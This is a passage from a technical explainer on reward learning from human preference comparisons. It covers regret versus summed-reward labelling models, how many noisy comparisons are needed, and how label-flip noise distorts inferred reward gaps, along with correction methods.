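| Summed reward | yes | not always | yes |
| Regret | if beliefs are correct | if beliefs are correct | if beliefs are correct |
| Bootstrapped return | not always | not always | yes |

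A learner that assumes regret when people actually sum rewards can learn very bad behaviour. Suppose a robot in a good state gets a slightly negative reward for staying and zero for moving, but moving takes it to a bad state where every action gives a reward of −1. A labeller who sums rewards and compares single steps from the good state prefers moving. A learner that assumes regret infers that moving is optimal and sends the robot to the bad state. In simulated grids, Knox and colleagues likewise found that assuming summed reward for labels based on regret worked better than assuming regret for labels based on summed reward.

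The van labels don't fully support the bootstrapped model, though. The model ignores the value of the starting state, but people in the experiment gave that value about half as much weight as summed reward. Knox and colleagues fitted a version of the model with accurate values of V, and the regret model did at least as well at every data size. Marklund and Van Roy note that a term for the starting state would be easy to add. But if the learner had to estimate that term too, it could recover the reward only up to potential shaping, because changes in the two state terms could cancel any shaping.

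### Teaching people to fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to get people to give answers that fit a chosen model, instead of looking for a model that better described people. They used the delivery game again and compared each intervention with a control group. The table shows whether people's answers moved towards the chosen model.

| Intervention | People per group | Towards summed reward | Towards regret |
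|---|---|---|---|
| Showing each clip's summed reward or regret | 39–43 | yes | yes |
| Teaching people to calculate it | 10 | yes | yes |
| Teaching it, then switching to a new game | 10 | yes | no |
| Changing the question | 9 | slightly | too little to be statistically significant |

Showing the numbers isn't possible in practice, because it requires knowing the hidden reward, but changing the question takes almost no effort. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while the other groups answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

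In the new game, people who had learned to calculate regret reported more trouble concentrating. They also had less room to improve, because the control group already followed regret fairly closely. Regret described the untrained control group's preferences better than summed reward described the preferences of people trained to use summed reward. This supports the original finding in a second game, though with only ten people per group.

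The learned policies generally improved when people's labels came closer to the preference model the learner assumed. The exception was teaching people to sum rewards in the original game, which led to worse policies than the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to limits on what summed-reward labels can reveal about the reward. Labels that fit the assumed model may therefore be less useful than labels that don't, if the model leaves out information the learner needs.

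A last experiment added tunnels that move the van to a random place, so that a bad decision could turn out well. One group saw the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which was meant to make people count good luck in a clip's favour. The question instead moved their answers significantly towards regret, which ignores luck.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that researchers could deliberately collect both summed-reward labels and regret labels. In a lottery, for example, summed-reward labels show that winning is better than losing, while regret labels show that buying the ticket was a mistake.

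## How many noisy comparisons a small task needs

Even if unlimited labels would identify a reward, learning it can take far more labels than anyone could collect. If labellers judge runs by summed reward and follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the number needed depends on which runs they compare and on whether the goal is to learn the sizes of the rewards or only their order.

### Linking the rewards in a chain

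Drago and colleagues' sorting argument assumed labellers who never err, but they also work out the noisy case for the same task of S states, A actions and H steps. They write a trajectory as a list of SAH zeros and ones, with a one marking the state-action pair that occurs at each step. Subtracting one trajectory's list from the other's gives the comparison's query vector. State-action pairs that both trajectories visit at the same step cancel to zero, so the nonzero entries mark the rewards that affect the label. Two comparisons with the same query vector therefore give the same information, even if their trajectories differ.

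If two trajectories differ at only one step, the log-odds of the label equal the difference between two rewards. Each step has SA rewards, and SA − 1 differences are enough to link them all, as when the first is compared with the second, the second with the third, and so on. Drago and colleagues call this a query chain. A learner given the exact choice probabilities would need H(SA − 1) of them. With 10 states, 4 actions and 5 steps, that is 195 probabilities, whereas finding only the order of the rewards from error-free answers takes at least 800 comparisons.

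Comparisons leave one constant per step undetermined, because adding the same amount to every reward at that step changes no difference in return. These constants don't affect which policy is best, since every episode has H steps. No other ambiguity remains because the learner may show any sequence of state-action pairs, even one the environment could never produce. If it could show only real runs, potential shaping would usually leave more of the reward undetermined. In the courier task, for example, moving 3 units of reward from the second road move to the first changes no comparison of real runs, but it would change the labels if the learner could show the robot delivering from the lane after some other first move.

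### The price of one probability

In reality the learner has to estimate each probability from n labels. The share of labels that favour one run has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The slope of the log-odds at p is 1/(p(1 − p)), so a small error in the share becomes an error 1/(p(1 − p)) times as large in the return gap. Multiplying the variance by the square of the slope gives

variance of the estimated gap ≈ 1 / (n p(1 − p))

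The table compares the cost of measuring a gap with the cost of finding out which run is better.

| Chance that a label favours the better run | Return gap | Labels for a standard error of 0.1 in the gap | Labels for a 95% chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 400 | neither run is better |
| 55% | 0.2 | 400 | 270 |
| 75% | 1.1 | 530 | 9 |
| 95% | 2.9 | 2,100 | 1 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 10,100 | 1 |

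When two runs differ greatly in return, a few labels are enough to show which is better, but measuring the gap takes many, because its size shows only in how often people choose the worse run. Estimating the gap with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 100 of these rare choices. In the courier task, taking the road returns 6 more than standing down, and only one label in about 400 favours standing down, so measuring the gap directly takes about 40,500 labels.

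The number of labels needed grows exponentially with the gap d, since 1/(p(1 − p)) equals 2 + e^d + e^−d. A gap of 10 would take 2.2 million labels.

### Short links or a common reference

Using intermediate runs can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Each wasted move lowers the courier's return by 2, so a road delivery with one wasted move returns 4, and one with two wasted moves returns 2. Together with standing down and the normal delivery, these runs split the gap of 6 into three gaps of 2. The variances of the three estimates add up, so to keep the total at 0.01, each estimate needs a third of that variance, which takes about 2,900 labels. The total is about 8,600 labels, roughly a fifth of what the direct comparison needs.

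Splitting the gap further doesn't help. Six gaps of 1 would take 18,300 labels in total, because the errors add up over more links. The total is lowest when each link has a gap of about 2.4, where 92% of labels favour the better run. With links of that size, the number of labels grows with the square of the total gap instead of exponentially. A gap of 10, split into four, takes about 23,000 labels.

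This only works if suitable intermediate runs exist and the learner can find them. Chen, Chen and colleagues address the exponential growth in the number of comparisons in *Avoiding exp(r) Scaling in RLHF through Preference-Based Exploration* (2025). Drago and colleagues cite this paper among methods that choose each comparison based on earlier answers.

Drago and colleagues measure the quality of a set of comparisons by its index, the smallest value of p(1 − p) in the set, where p is the probability that one trajectory is preferred to the other. The index is at most 0.25, and a higher index lowers their bound on the number of labels. The chain with the highest index compares each reward with its neighbour in sorted order. They conclude that a learner should compare trajectories that are as similar as possible. They find this counterintuitive, because one might expect lopsided comparisons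 to be more informative, and suggest that it may be a limitation of the Bradley–Terry model for this purpose.

But the index does not account for how the comparisons connect the rewards. Suppose one step has 40 evenly spaced rewards, and the learner must estimate the gap between any two of them with a standard error of at most 0.14. It could compare each reward with the next, or compare every reward with one near the middle.

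| Range of the rewards | Labels for a chain of neighbours | Labels with a common reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 305,000 | 23,000 |
| 0 to 20 | 325,000 | 11 million |

The chain has the higher index in both rows. With the narrow range, it still needs 13 times as many comparisons as a common reference, because its estimate of the gap between the lowest and highest rewards combines the errors of 39 links, while the estimate from a common reference combines only two errors. When the rewards are far apart, the chain needs fewer comparisons, because comparisons with the reference become too lopsided.

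The published bound also overstates how much lopsided comparisons increase the number needed. It grows as 1/V², where V is the index, while the variance formula gives 1/V. The bound grows faster because its proof uses Hoeffding's inequality to limit the error in each estimated probability. That inequality allows for as much random variation at p = 0.99 as at p = 0.5, although labels vary much less when almost everyone agrees. Going from p = 0.5 to p = 0.99 therefore multiplies the bound by about 640, while the variance formula gives a factor of 25.

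### Searching for a good chain

A learner can't sort the rewards before it has any labels, so Drago and colleagues' algorithm starts by asking about every pair at a step, once per round. It keeps upper and lower estimates of p(1 − p) for each pair, and drops a pair once it is very unlikely to belong to a near-optimal chain. When the remaining chains are close enough in quality, the algorithm picks one and uses the rest of its labels on that chain. Drago and colleagues prove that the total number of labels is of the same order as for a learner that knew the best chain from the start.

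The experiments used randomly generated tasks with five steps. The smallest has three states and three actions, which gives 36 pairs to ask about at each step. With rewards between 0 and 5, the search took 191,250 rounds on average when the chain's index had to be within about 10% of the best. Allowing the index to be within a factor of two of the best reduced the average to 4,560 rounds, and the resulting chains were almost as good.

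Even 4,560 rounds could require 164,000 labels per step, whereas measuring all eight links of the worst possible chain to a standard error of 0.1 would take at most 120,000. For a task this small, searching for a good chain is therefore worthwhile only if the learner needs much greater precision.

The learned policies needed far less precision than the theory requires. In the same tasks, the algorithm allowed an error of up to 7.5 in the reward estimates, more than the whole range of a single reward. The policies still earned 17.85 on average, compared with 17.88 for the best policy. Drago and colleagues explain that the actual errors were much smaller than permitted because their label counts assume the worst case.

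### Why large margins can also help

Pukdee and colleagues find that learning works better when margins, the gaps between true scores, are large. This looks like the opposite conclusion, but they count a prediction as correct if it puts two items in the right order, even if the estimated gap is far too large or too small.

An estimate can reverse the order of two items only if its error is at least as large as the true gap. Choose any threshold k. Pairs closer together than k may come out in the wrong order, and pairs further apart do so only if the error is at least k. Errors that large are rare when the average squared error is small compared with k². This leads to their bound, which holds for every k above 0:

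accuracy ≥ share of test pairs with a gap of at least k − constant × complexity / (k² × connectivity)

The complexity term shrinks as the number of labels grows, and is larger for a richer set of candidate score functions. Connectivity measures how well the labelled pairs constrain the scores that matter in the test. It is low if two candidate functions can nearly agree on the labelled pairs but differ widely on the test items. If each item has its own score, connectivity is proportional to the second-smallest eigenvalue of the comparison graph's Laplacian, a matrix that records which items are compared and how often. A long chain has low connectivity for the same reason that it needed many comparisons in the example with 40 rewards.

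Most of the conflict with Drago and colleagues disappears when measuring the scores is treated as a separate goal from predicting the order of items. The accuracy bound uses the margins of the test pairs, while the index describes the pairs that people label. A learner could use close comparisons to measure the scores and then predict the order of items that are far apart.

In Pukdee and colleagues' proof, the complexity term also grows with the largest gap the learner allows, because it contains a factor of 1/c, where c is p(1 − p) at that gap. Their main experiments hardly test this effect, because scores lie between −1 and 1 and the gap is therefore at most 2. At a gap of 2, a label still provides 42% as much information about the size of the gap as a label on a tie.

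In one of these experiments, a small neural network learned to rank 16 items. Pukdee and colleagues compared the original scores with evenly spaced scores in the same order, which makes the smallest gap as large as possible. Even spacing improved accuracy most with few labels, especially on pairs whose original scores were closest.

Another experiment varied which items were on the losing side of comparisons. Choosing mostly very good or mostly very bad items for that side lowered connectivity. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. Directly improving connectivity helped only when the margins were already large.

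They also trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four real preference datasets and tested them all on comparisons from UltraFeedback, a general-purpose dataset.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity to the test data (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

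SHP did better than the first two datasets despite smaller margins, which fits the theory. But four datasets are little evidence, and PKU-SafeRLHF slightly outperformed HH-RLHF despite having about a quarter of its connectivity. UltraFeedback also had the advantage of matching the test data.

### Behaviour missing from the data

So far, the learner has been able to choose what people compare, but often it has only a fixed dataset. If a courier dataset contains road deliveries and stand-downs but no shortcuts, its labels are equally consistent with a successful shortcut being worth 8 or 80. More labels on the same kinds of runs would not show which value is right. A neural network will still assign the shortcut some reward, but that value depends on how the network generalises.

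Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, measure this problem with a coverage coefficient, C. For each state and action at each step, they divide how often a policy visits that pair by how often the data do, and C is the largest of these ratios. If one run in 20 in the data takes the shortcut, C is 20 for the policy that always takes it, and if no run does, C is infinite.

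Having too few comparisons for some options is risky because the learner picks the option with the highest estimated return, and some estimates are high by luck. Suppose the data measure the road well but include only three comparisons between the road and each of 20 alternatives, each truly worth 1 less. Each alternative has an 18% chance of winning at least two of its three comparisons. The chance that at least one of the 20 looks better than the road is therefore 98%, so the learner will nearly always pick a worse option.

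A pessimistic learner judges each option by the lowest return reasonably consistent with the labels. At a 95% confidence bound, even an alternative that won all three comparisons could plausibly be worth 0.54 less than the road, so the learner keeps to the road. It would also reject a better alternative if the data contained only three comparisons of it.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) study this problem in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, they proved that the usual Bradley–Terry fit converges when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, but that a policy trained on the fitted reward can still fail. Training on a pessimistic version of that reward succeeds if the data cover the relevant behaviour well enough.

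### One label for a whole trajectory

Ren and Xie use pessimism in a task with many steps. They first assume that each trajectory in a fixed dataset comes with a single noisy measurement of its return. Their algorithm repeats two operations:

1. It looks for step rewards and long-term values that fit the measurements and agree with each other. It also favours those that make the current policy look worse compared with the behaviour in the data.
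2. It changes the policy so that actions with higher estimated values become more likely.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the functions the learner can represent meet suitable assumptions, the learner needs a number of trajectories proportional to H⁴C/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, to come within ε of the best policy. Here C is the best policy's coverage coefficient. The guarantee is weak when the data rarely contain what the best policy does, and pessimism can't fix this.

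Ren and Xie also prove that no algorithm can improve on the H⁴ growth in general. Their hard example has two actions, one state per step and predictable transitions, and the data cover the best policy well. Doubling the episode length still multiplies the number of trajectories needed by 16. When the learner sees the reward for every step, the corresponding lower bound grows only as H³, so doubling the length multiplies it by eight. They attribute the extra factor of H to combining all the step rewards into one number.

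When Bradley–Terry comparisons replace the measurements, the main term keeps the same dependence on H and C but gains constants that depend on the preference model. Returns now range from 0 to H, so for a labeller of fixed consistency, p(1 − p) at the largest gap shrinks roughly as e^−H. If the constants grow as p(1 − p) shrinks, long episodes could need far more comparisons than the H⁴ factor alone implies.

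The result also depends on return being a sum. Ren and Xie consider tasks in which a trajectory counts as a success only if every step succeeds. Nearly every trajectory in the data may then fail, and the learner can't tell from a failure which step caused it. In their 20-step example, no learner can guarantee an average success rate within one eighth of the best with fewer than 260,000 labelled trajectories, even if the data cover each separate step well.

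### Diminishing returns from more labels

A learner that only needs to find a good response, rather than learn every reward, faces a different limit. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* examines how much a policy can improve with M comparisons. In its model, the true rewards of possible responses follow a normal distribution, so the best of m random responses exceeds the average by about √(2 ln m) standard deviations. Doubling that lead would require m⁴ responses.

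M comparisons can involve at most 2M responses, so the achievable gain grows no faster than √(ln M). A simple procedure comes close to this limit by comparing every pair among about √(2M) responses and scoring each response by the share of comparisons it wins. If labellers err according to the Bradley–Terry model, their mistakes largely average out as the number of opponents grows, and the gain still grows roughly as √(ln M).

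The gain also depends on how far the policy may move from its starting point. If K is the permitted Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original policy, the gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of ln M and K. Increasing only the larger of the two, whether by collecting more labels or by letting the policy move further, doesn't help.

The study tested the part about labels with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. A smaller language model generated 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the researchers divided each prompt's answers into 300 pairs. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they used each trained model to select the highest-scoring answer from up to 8,192 candidates, then scored that answer with the 70-billion-parameter model. They recorded the highest average score each trained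 model reached at any number of candidates.

No answer appeared in more than one pair, so the reward models could link answers across pairs only through shared features. For the smallest reward model and error-free labels, the predicted curve, proportional to √(ln M), explained 99.2% of the variation, while a straight line in M explained only 57.1%. A curve proportional to ln M explained 99.0%, so this experiment barely distinguishes it from the predicted curve. Over the range tested, M grows 500-fold while √(ln M) grows by only 40%.

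In the noisy runs, 33.6% of the labels differed from the error-free ones. If every pair had the same gap, a gap of about 0.7 would produce this error rate. Labels this noisy are nearly as informative as possible about the size of a gap, but each gives little information about which answer is better.

With noise, the predicted curve still explained 94.7% to 96.3% of the variation, compared with 97.0% to 99.2% without it. For the smallest reward model, ln M now fitted very slightly better than its square root. A program drew the mistakes from the Bradley–Terry model, so they became rarer as the gap in return grew, as the learner assumed.

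## Labels that are wrong more often than the model allows

Under the Bradley–Terry model, mistakes become rarer as the gap in return grows. Real labellers also make mistakes that don't depend on the gap, such as pressing the wrong key or mixing up the clips. These mistakes don't change the estimated order of returns if they affect fewer than half the labels, but they distort the estimated gaps, and collecting more labels doesn't correct this.

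### A constant flip rate

Suppose a labeller prefers run A to run B with Bradley–Terry probability p, and a slip then reverses the answer with probability e, whatever the pair. The label favours A if the labeller preferred A and didn't slip, or preferred B and did. The observed probability is therefore

q = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

If a labeller's answer is flipped with probability e, the probability P of choosing a given segment becomes (1 − e)P + e(1 − P). "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) assumes that labellers answer at random 10% of the time. On average, half of those random answers are the opposite of what the labeller would otherwise have chosen, so e = 0.05 and the adjusted probability is 0.05 + 0.9P.

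Suppose the model says a label favours a given run with probability p, and errors flip each label with probability e, which changes that probability to q. If e is below one half, q is above 50% exactly when p is, so the majority of labels still favours the better run. Finding the majority takes more labels because its lead over 50% is multiplied by 1 − 2e. For close pairs, the number of labels needed is multiplied by 1/(1 − 2e)², which is about 2.8 at e = 0.2 and 25 at e = 0.4.

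The gaps change unevenly in size. The table shows the gap that a learner would infer from the log-odds of q if it doesn't account for the slips.

| True gap | Inferred gap, e = 0.05 | Inferred gap, e = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 1.68 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 2.65 | 1.32 |
| 6 | 2.90 | 1.38 |
| No limit | 2.94 | 1.39 |

At e = 0.2, very small gaps shrink to about 60% of their true size, while a gap of 6 shrinks to less than a quarter. Multiplying the inferred rewards by a constant can't correct this, because a gap of 4 looks only 1.3 times as large as a gap of 2.

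### A gamble that slips make look bad

The distortion can change which action looks best. Suppose an agent can choose between a safe outcome worth 0 and a gamble that gains 3 with probability 0.4 and loses 1.8 with probability 0.6. The gamble has an expected value of 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1.8 = 0.12, so it is the better choice.

Labellers compare each outcome of the gamble with the safe outcome and mistakenly reverse 20% of their answers. They choose the win over the safe outcome 77.2% of the time, and the safe outcome over the loss 71.5% of the time. The log-odds give fitted values of about 1.22 for the win and −0.92 for the loss, relative to the safe outcome. The gamble therefore appears to be worth 0.4 × 1.22 − 0.6 × 0.92, or about −0.06, so the learner chooses the safe outcome.

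That mistake loses only 0.12 per choice, but the loss can be much greater when the stakes are larger. If the gamble gained 30 with probability 0.3 and lost 1.8 otherwise, it would be worth 7.74. The fitted value of the win could not exceed 1.39, so the gamble would appear to be worth −0.23.

Flipping labels at a constant rate preserves the order of the returns and the order of the gaps between them. These errors would therefore do no harm if the win and the loss were equally likely, or in a task with no randomness where labellers compare whole runs.

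### The closest model depends on the comparisons

Even when slips make the Bradley–Terry assumption false, the fit converges to the closest Bradley–Terry model, and the loss shows why. For one pair with observed probability q and predicted probability p̂, the average loss per label is

−q ln p̂ − (1 − q) ln(1 − p̂) = H(q) + KL(q, p̂)

The first term, H(q), measures how unpredictable the labels themselves are, which no model can reduce. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the observed and predicted probabilities, which training can reduce. In Theorem 5.2, Pukdee and colleagues average this over the pairs in the data, so pairs that nobody compares have no weight.

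This means the choice of pairs can affect the answer even with unlimited labels. In the gamble, labellers would favour the win over the loss 79.5% of the time once slips are included. The table shows what the learner would infer from different sets of comparisons.

| Pairs that people compare | Value of the win | Value of the loss | Apparent value of the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win–safe and safe–loss | 1.22 | −0.92 | −0.06 |
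| Win–safe and win–loss | 1.22 | −0.14 | 0.40 |
| Win–loss and safe–loss | 0.44 | −0.92 | −0.38 |
| All three, equally often | 0.97 | −0.70 | −0.03 |
| Any of these, without slips | 3 | −1.8 | 0.12 |

The fitted model reproduces the observed frequencies exactly in the first three rows, because two comparisons among three outcomes are too few to test it. It fails to fit only the fourth row, where the closest model predicts majorities of 72.5%, 66.8% and 84.2%, while the observed majorities are 77.2%, 71.5% and 79.5%.

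Even a perfect fit on a large set of comparisons doesn't show that the labels reflect good judgement. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if someone draws each winner from one source and each loser independently from another, the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. An item's score is then the logarithm of how many times more often the winning source produces it than the losing source does. For example, if a dataset always marks a strong language model's answers as winners over a weak model's, an answer that the strong model gives three times as often as the weak one scores ln 3, or about 1.1, regardless of its quality.

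### Working out the flip rate

Inferred gaps that don't add up can reveal a constant flip rate. In the gamble, the win's inferred lead over the safe outcome is 1.22 and the safe outcome's lead over the loss is 0.92, so the win should lead the loss by 2.14, but the direct comparison gives only 1.36.

Three observed frequencies are enough to solve for the two true gaps and the flip rate. Let u, v and w be the amounts by which the win–safe, safe–loss and win–loss majorities exceed one half. Requiring the corrected gaps to add up gives

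(½ − e)² = uvw / (u + v − w)

Here u, v and w are 0.272, 0.215 and 0.295, so the right-hand side is about 0.09 and e is 0.2. Correcting the frequencies for this rate gives true gaps of 3, 1.8 and 4.8, and the first two now sum to the third.

This takes a lot of data, because near the ceiling of 80% a small change in frequency means a large change in the gap. Without slips, the learner would need about 1,800 labels on each of two pairs to show that the gamble is worth taking, with its estimated value two standard errors above zero. With a known flip rate of 0.2, it would need about 14,500 on each. If it also had to estimate the rate, it would need about 21,000 on each of three pairs.

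The calculation also assumes that the underlying curve is logistic. A different curve could stop the gaps from adding up, and three pairs provide only one check. With more varied comparisons, the learner can recover the reward up to scale without separating the slips from the rest of the noise. This is because a constant flip rate in effect replaces the logistic curve with one that levels off at e and 1 − e, so Kallus's argument about unknown curves applies.

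Assuming a flip rate that is too high or too low can distort the inferred gap. Suppose the learner assumes a rate of 5% when the true rate is zero. It will infer a gap of 1.13 when the true gap is 1, and 3.52 when the true gap is 2.5. When the true gap is 3, 95.3% of labels favor the better option. The assumed model can't produce a majority above 95%, so no finite gap can match the data.

### When some pairs are harder than others

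A single flip rate is often unrealistic. People probably slip more often when clips are long, when an important event is easy to miss, or when judging an answer takes expertise. Each pair then has its own flip rate:

q(A, B) = e(A, B) + (1 − 2e(A, B)) p(A, B)

Each new pair now adds an unknown flip rate along with its observed frequency. If 75% of labels favour A, A could lead by 1.1 with no labels flipped, or by 2 with 17% flipped. B could even lead by 2, if 83% were flipped. Ruling out flip rates above one half would make the order reliable again, but A's lead could still be any value of 1.1 or more.

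Requiring the gaps to add up no longer helps. In the gamble, any values for the win and the loss fit the labels as long as each of the three gaps is at least as large as the one inferred from its labels. If the win is worth 3, the loss could be −1.8, which makes the gamble a good choice, or −10, which makes it a bad one. We couldn't distinguish these cases even with unlimited labels of the same kind.

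The simulations of irrational behaviour showed that knowing how people err can make their errors informative, but the learner cannot work out how people err from these labels alone. It also needs either some labels known to be correct or an assumption about which pairs have similar error rates.

### Calibrating with a few clean labels

In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a small set of clean labels to estimate how the error rate varies across answers. Their method works with good-or-bad labels on single answers from language models, and they leave comparisons to future work. Each answer x has two error rates. μ(x) is the chance that it gets a bad label if it is good, and ν(x) is the chance that it gets a good label if it is bad. They note that these rates generally can't be identified from the error-prone labels alone.

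The method has two stages. In the first, a neural network guesses both error rates for every answer and uses them to work backwards from the noisy labels to estimated clean ones. Training adjusts the guesses until the estimated labels match the real clean labels on similar answers. In the second stage, a reward model trains on the noisy labels with a corrected loss. If both error rates equal e, the corrected loss for a label is

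[(1 − e) × loss for that label − e × loss for the opposite label] / (1 − 2e)

At an error rate of e = 0.2, the corrected loss is 1.33 times the usual loss minus 0.33 times the loss for the opposite label. Averaged over the labeling errors, it equals the loss on the true label, so the errors cause no bias if the estimated error rates are right.

Pan and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.2 that the estimated rates converge to the true ones under several conditions. For every answer, the two estimated rates must add up to less than 1 by some fixed margin. The clean examples matched to each answer must all become ever more similar to it, and they must include both good and bad ones. The theorem also assumes, without proving it, that the distribution of recovered labels converges to that of the clean labels. These conditions are hard to meet when only a small share of the data is clean, since an unusual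 answer may have no close neighbours with reliable labels.

The team turned ratings from three public datasets into good-or-bad labels, kept 5% of them clean, and flipped some of the rest at rates that varied by answer. They then measured how much of the variation in clean test labels each reward model explained. A negative score means the model did worse than always predicting the average.

| Dataset | No correction | One rate for all answers | A rate for each answer |
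|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | −19% | 10% | 34% |
| UltraFeedback | 38% | 42% | 48% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 65% | 69% | 80% |

Estimating a separate error rate for each answer helped most on every dataset. But the researchers generated the errors with a program, so the results don't show whether the method can find the errors that people make. The researchers suggest getting clean labels from experts or from repeated labelling, which removes random slips but not mistakes that most labellers share.

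### Fitting without clean labels

Other methods rely on an assumption about what errors look like instead of on clean labels. One of these is SelectiveRM, from *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026). It looks for labels that conflict with the labels of similar answers and leaves a chosen share of them out of training. When the team flipped 20% of the labels, SelectiveRM cut the average squared error on HelpSteer from 0.083 to 0.063. They acknowledge that the method relies on correct labels being more consistent across similar answers than wrong ones. It could therefore keep mistakes that follow a regular pattern and discard correct labels on unusual answers.

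Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, instead restrict what the reward model can learn. Their model scores an answer by adding up a small number of active features, none of which can be negative, which makes it harder to memorise individual wrong labels. They trained it on 40,000 comparisons with noise in 10% to 40% of the labels. At 40% noise, it beat an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit by up to 16.7% and did about as well as the ordinary fit did at 10% to 20% noise.

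This is good evidence about order, but not about the sizes of gaps. The benchmarks count how often a model ranks the better answer first, so a model could score perfectly while shrinking every large gap. Duan and colleagues also keep the Bradley–Terry formula for the labels, so with unlimited labels and a constant flip rate, their model would have the same distortion as an ordinary fit.

Label smoothing, a common technique that treats every label as slightly uncertain, makes the distortion worse. Training on a target of 80% instead of 100%, for example, has the same effect on the fit as a second round of random flips. With a flip rate of 0.2, a true gap of 2 is already fitted as 0.99, and smoothing by another 0.2 reduces it to 0.56. Smoothing can stop a model from becoming overconfident on a small dataset, but it doesn't correct for wrong labels.

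Some datasets also record how strongly people prefer one answer. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that assigns confidences of 95%, 85%, 75% and 65% to four levels of preference, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better". A fit that matches these targets gives gaps of 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6, so a researcher who picks the confidences also sets the gaps. Afsharrad and colleagues object to such choices and instead learn the boundaries between the levels from the labels. Their approach avoids the arbitrary numbers, but still assumes that everyone uses the same boundaries and that the noise has a known shape.

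### How published noise estimates were made

The SelectiveRM paper also estimates how much noise public datasets contain:

| Dataset | Who labelled it | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | people and language models | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | people | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | a language model | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | people | 39.0% |
| SHP | people | 47.8% |

Pan and colleagues got these figures from Cleanlab, a software library that flags labels when a trained classifier confidently disagrees with them, so the figures aren't measured flip rates. They don't describe anyone checking the flagged labels. A high figure could mean that the labellers made many mistakes or that the classifier did.

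The way the team prepared the data may explain some of the difference. HH-RLHF and SHP consist of comparisons, but the method needs labels on single answers. The team reports 321,600 samples for HH-RLHF, exactly twice the 160,800 comparisons in that dataset's training set, which suggests that they labelled every winner good and every loser bad. Such labels would look noisy even if nobody made a mistake, because a middling answer wins against a poor one and loses to an excellent one. If people compared random pairs from one pool without error, the best possible good-or-bad rule would still disagree with a quarter of these labels.

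### Human labels that contradict the reward

In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) checked human preference labels against the known reward for Adroit Pen, a task in which a simulated hand turns a pen to a target position. The labels came from people who had compared 100-step clips for an earlier project. The reward contradicted 60% of the labels in a dataset of human demonstrations and 55% in a dataset generated by a policy that imitates demonstrations.

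At face value, these labels were worse than coin tosses, but the samples were small. With 100 comparisons, each percentage has a standard error of about 5 points, so 55% is consistent with guessing and 60% is only two standard errors above 50%. Yang and colleagues don't explain how they treated ties. Counting ties as contradictions could have raised the figures.

The policies trained on these labels still did fairly well, even though a learner that followed mostly reversed labels should have learned to do the task badly. They scored 70 on the first dataset and 89 on the second, while a rival method called LiRE scored 4.5 and 14.4. The policies may have learned little from the labels, because the team had added a component that imitates the data, and demonstrations already show how to turn the pen. Learning from a fixed dataset can also produce reasonable behaviour even when the reward is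 wrong. The team calls this the survival instinct issue, and avoided a related collection of datasets in their main experiments because of it.

To test the effects of noise, Yang and colleagues corrupted labels from a program that compared clips of a simulated four-legged robot. Performance declined gradually as noise rose to 20%, and at that level their method still beat the alternatives. As the noise approached 50%, every method got worse and their method's advantage shrank. They conclude that label quality is the main limit on performance in Adroit.

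The comparison is not direct, because the paper describes the corruption in two ways. In the main text, noise reverses labels, but in the setup details it replaces a clear preference with either the opposite preference or a tie. If the two replacements are equally likely, a noise level of 50% reverses a quarter of the clear preferences and leaves half correct. Correct labels would still outnumber reversed ones by two to one, whereas in the Adroit data contradictions outnumbered agreements.

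### Mistakes or different standards

Calling these contradictions noise assumes that the labellers were trying to judge total reward. They may instead have preferred a steady grip or a smooth movement, even when the pen ended up further from its target. People who judge by regret would also systematically contradict summed reward. If they chose between the courier's road and a successful shortcut, a check against the returns would count 95% of their choices as errors.

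One of the examples in *CleanRM* has the same problem. A person needs support, and one answer offers practical help while the other offers empathy. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that both are reasonable, but they suppose the true preference is for practical help and count a vote for empathy as noise. A correction based on clean labels of this kind would teach the reward model the standards of whoever supplied them. Labellers in language-model training have different aims, so it isn't obvious whose preferences the reward should represent.

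Asking people the same question twice would help distinguish slips from different standards. Suppose a labeller has firm preferences that match the reward but slips independently on 60% of answers. Two answers to the same question would agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. A labeller who consistently used another standard could contradict the reward just as often but give the same answer both times. Yang and colleagues compared each label only with the reward, so they would have found 60% disagreement in either case.

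## Language models: comparing answers to the same prompt

People who label data for a language model usually compare two answers to the same prompt. The prompt is the starting state and the answer is the episode's only action, so clip length and discounting don't matter. But these labels don't show how an answer to one prompt compares with an answer to another.

### A separate constant for each prompt

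Let r(x, y) be the reward of answer y to prompt x. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of preferring y₁ to y₂ are r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂). Suppose a second reward, r′, gives the same log-odds for every pair of answers to x. Rearranging gives

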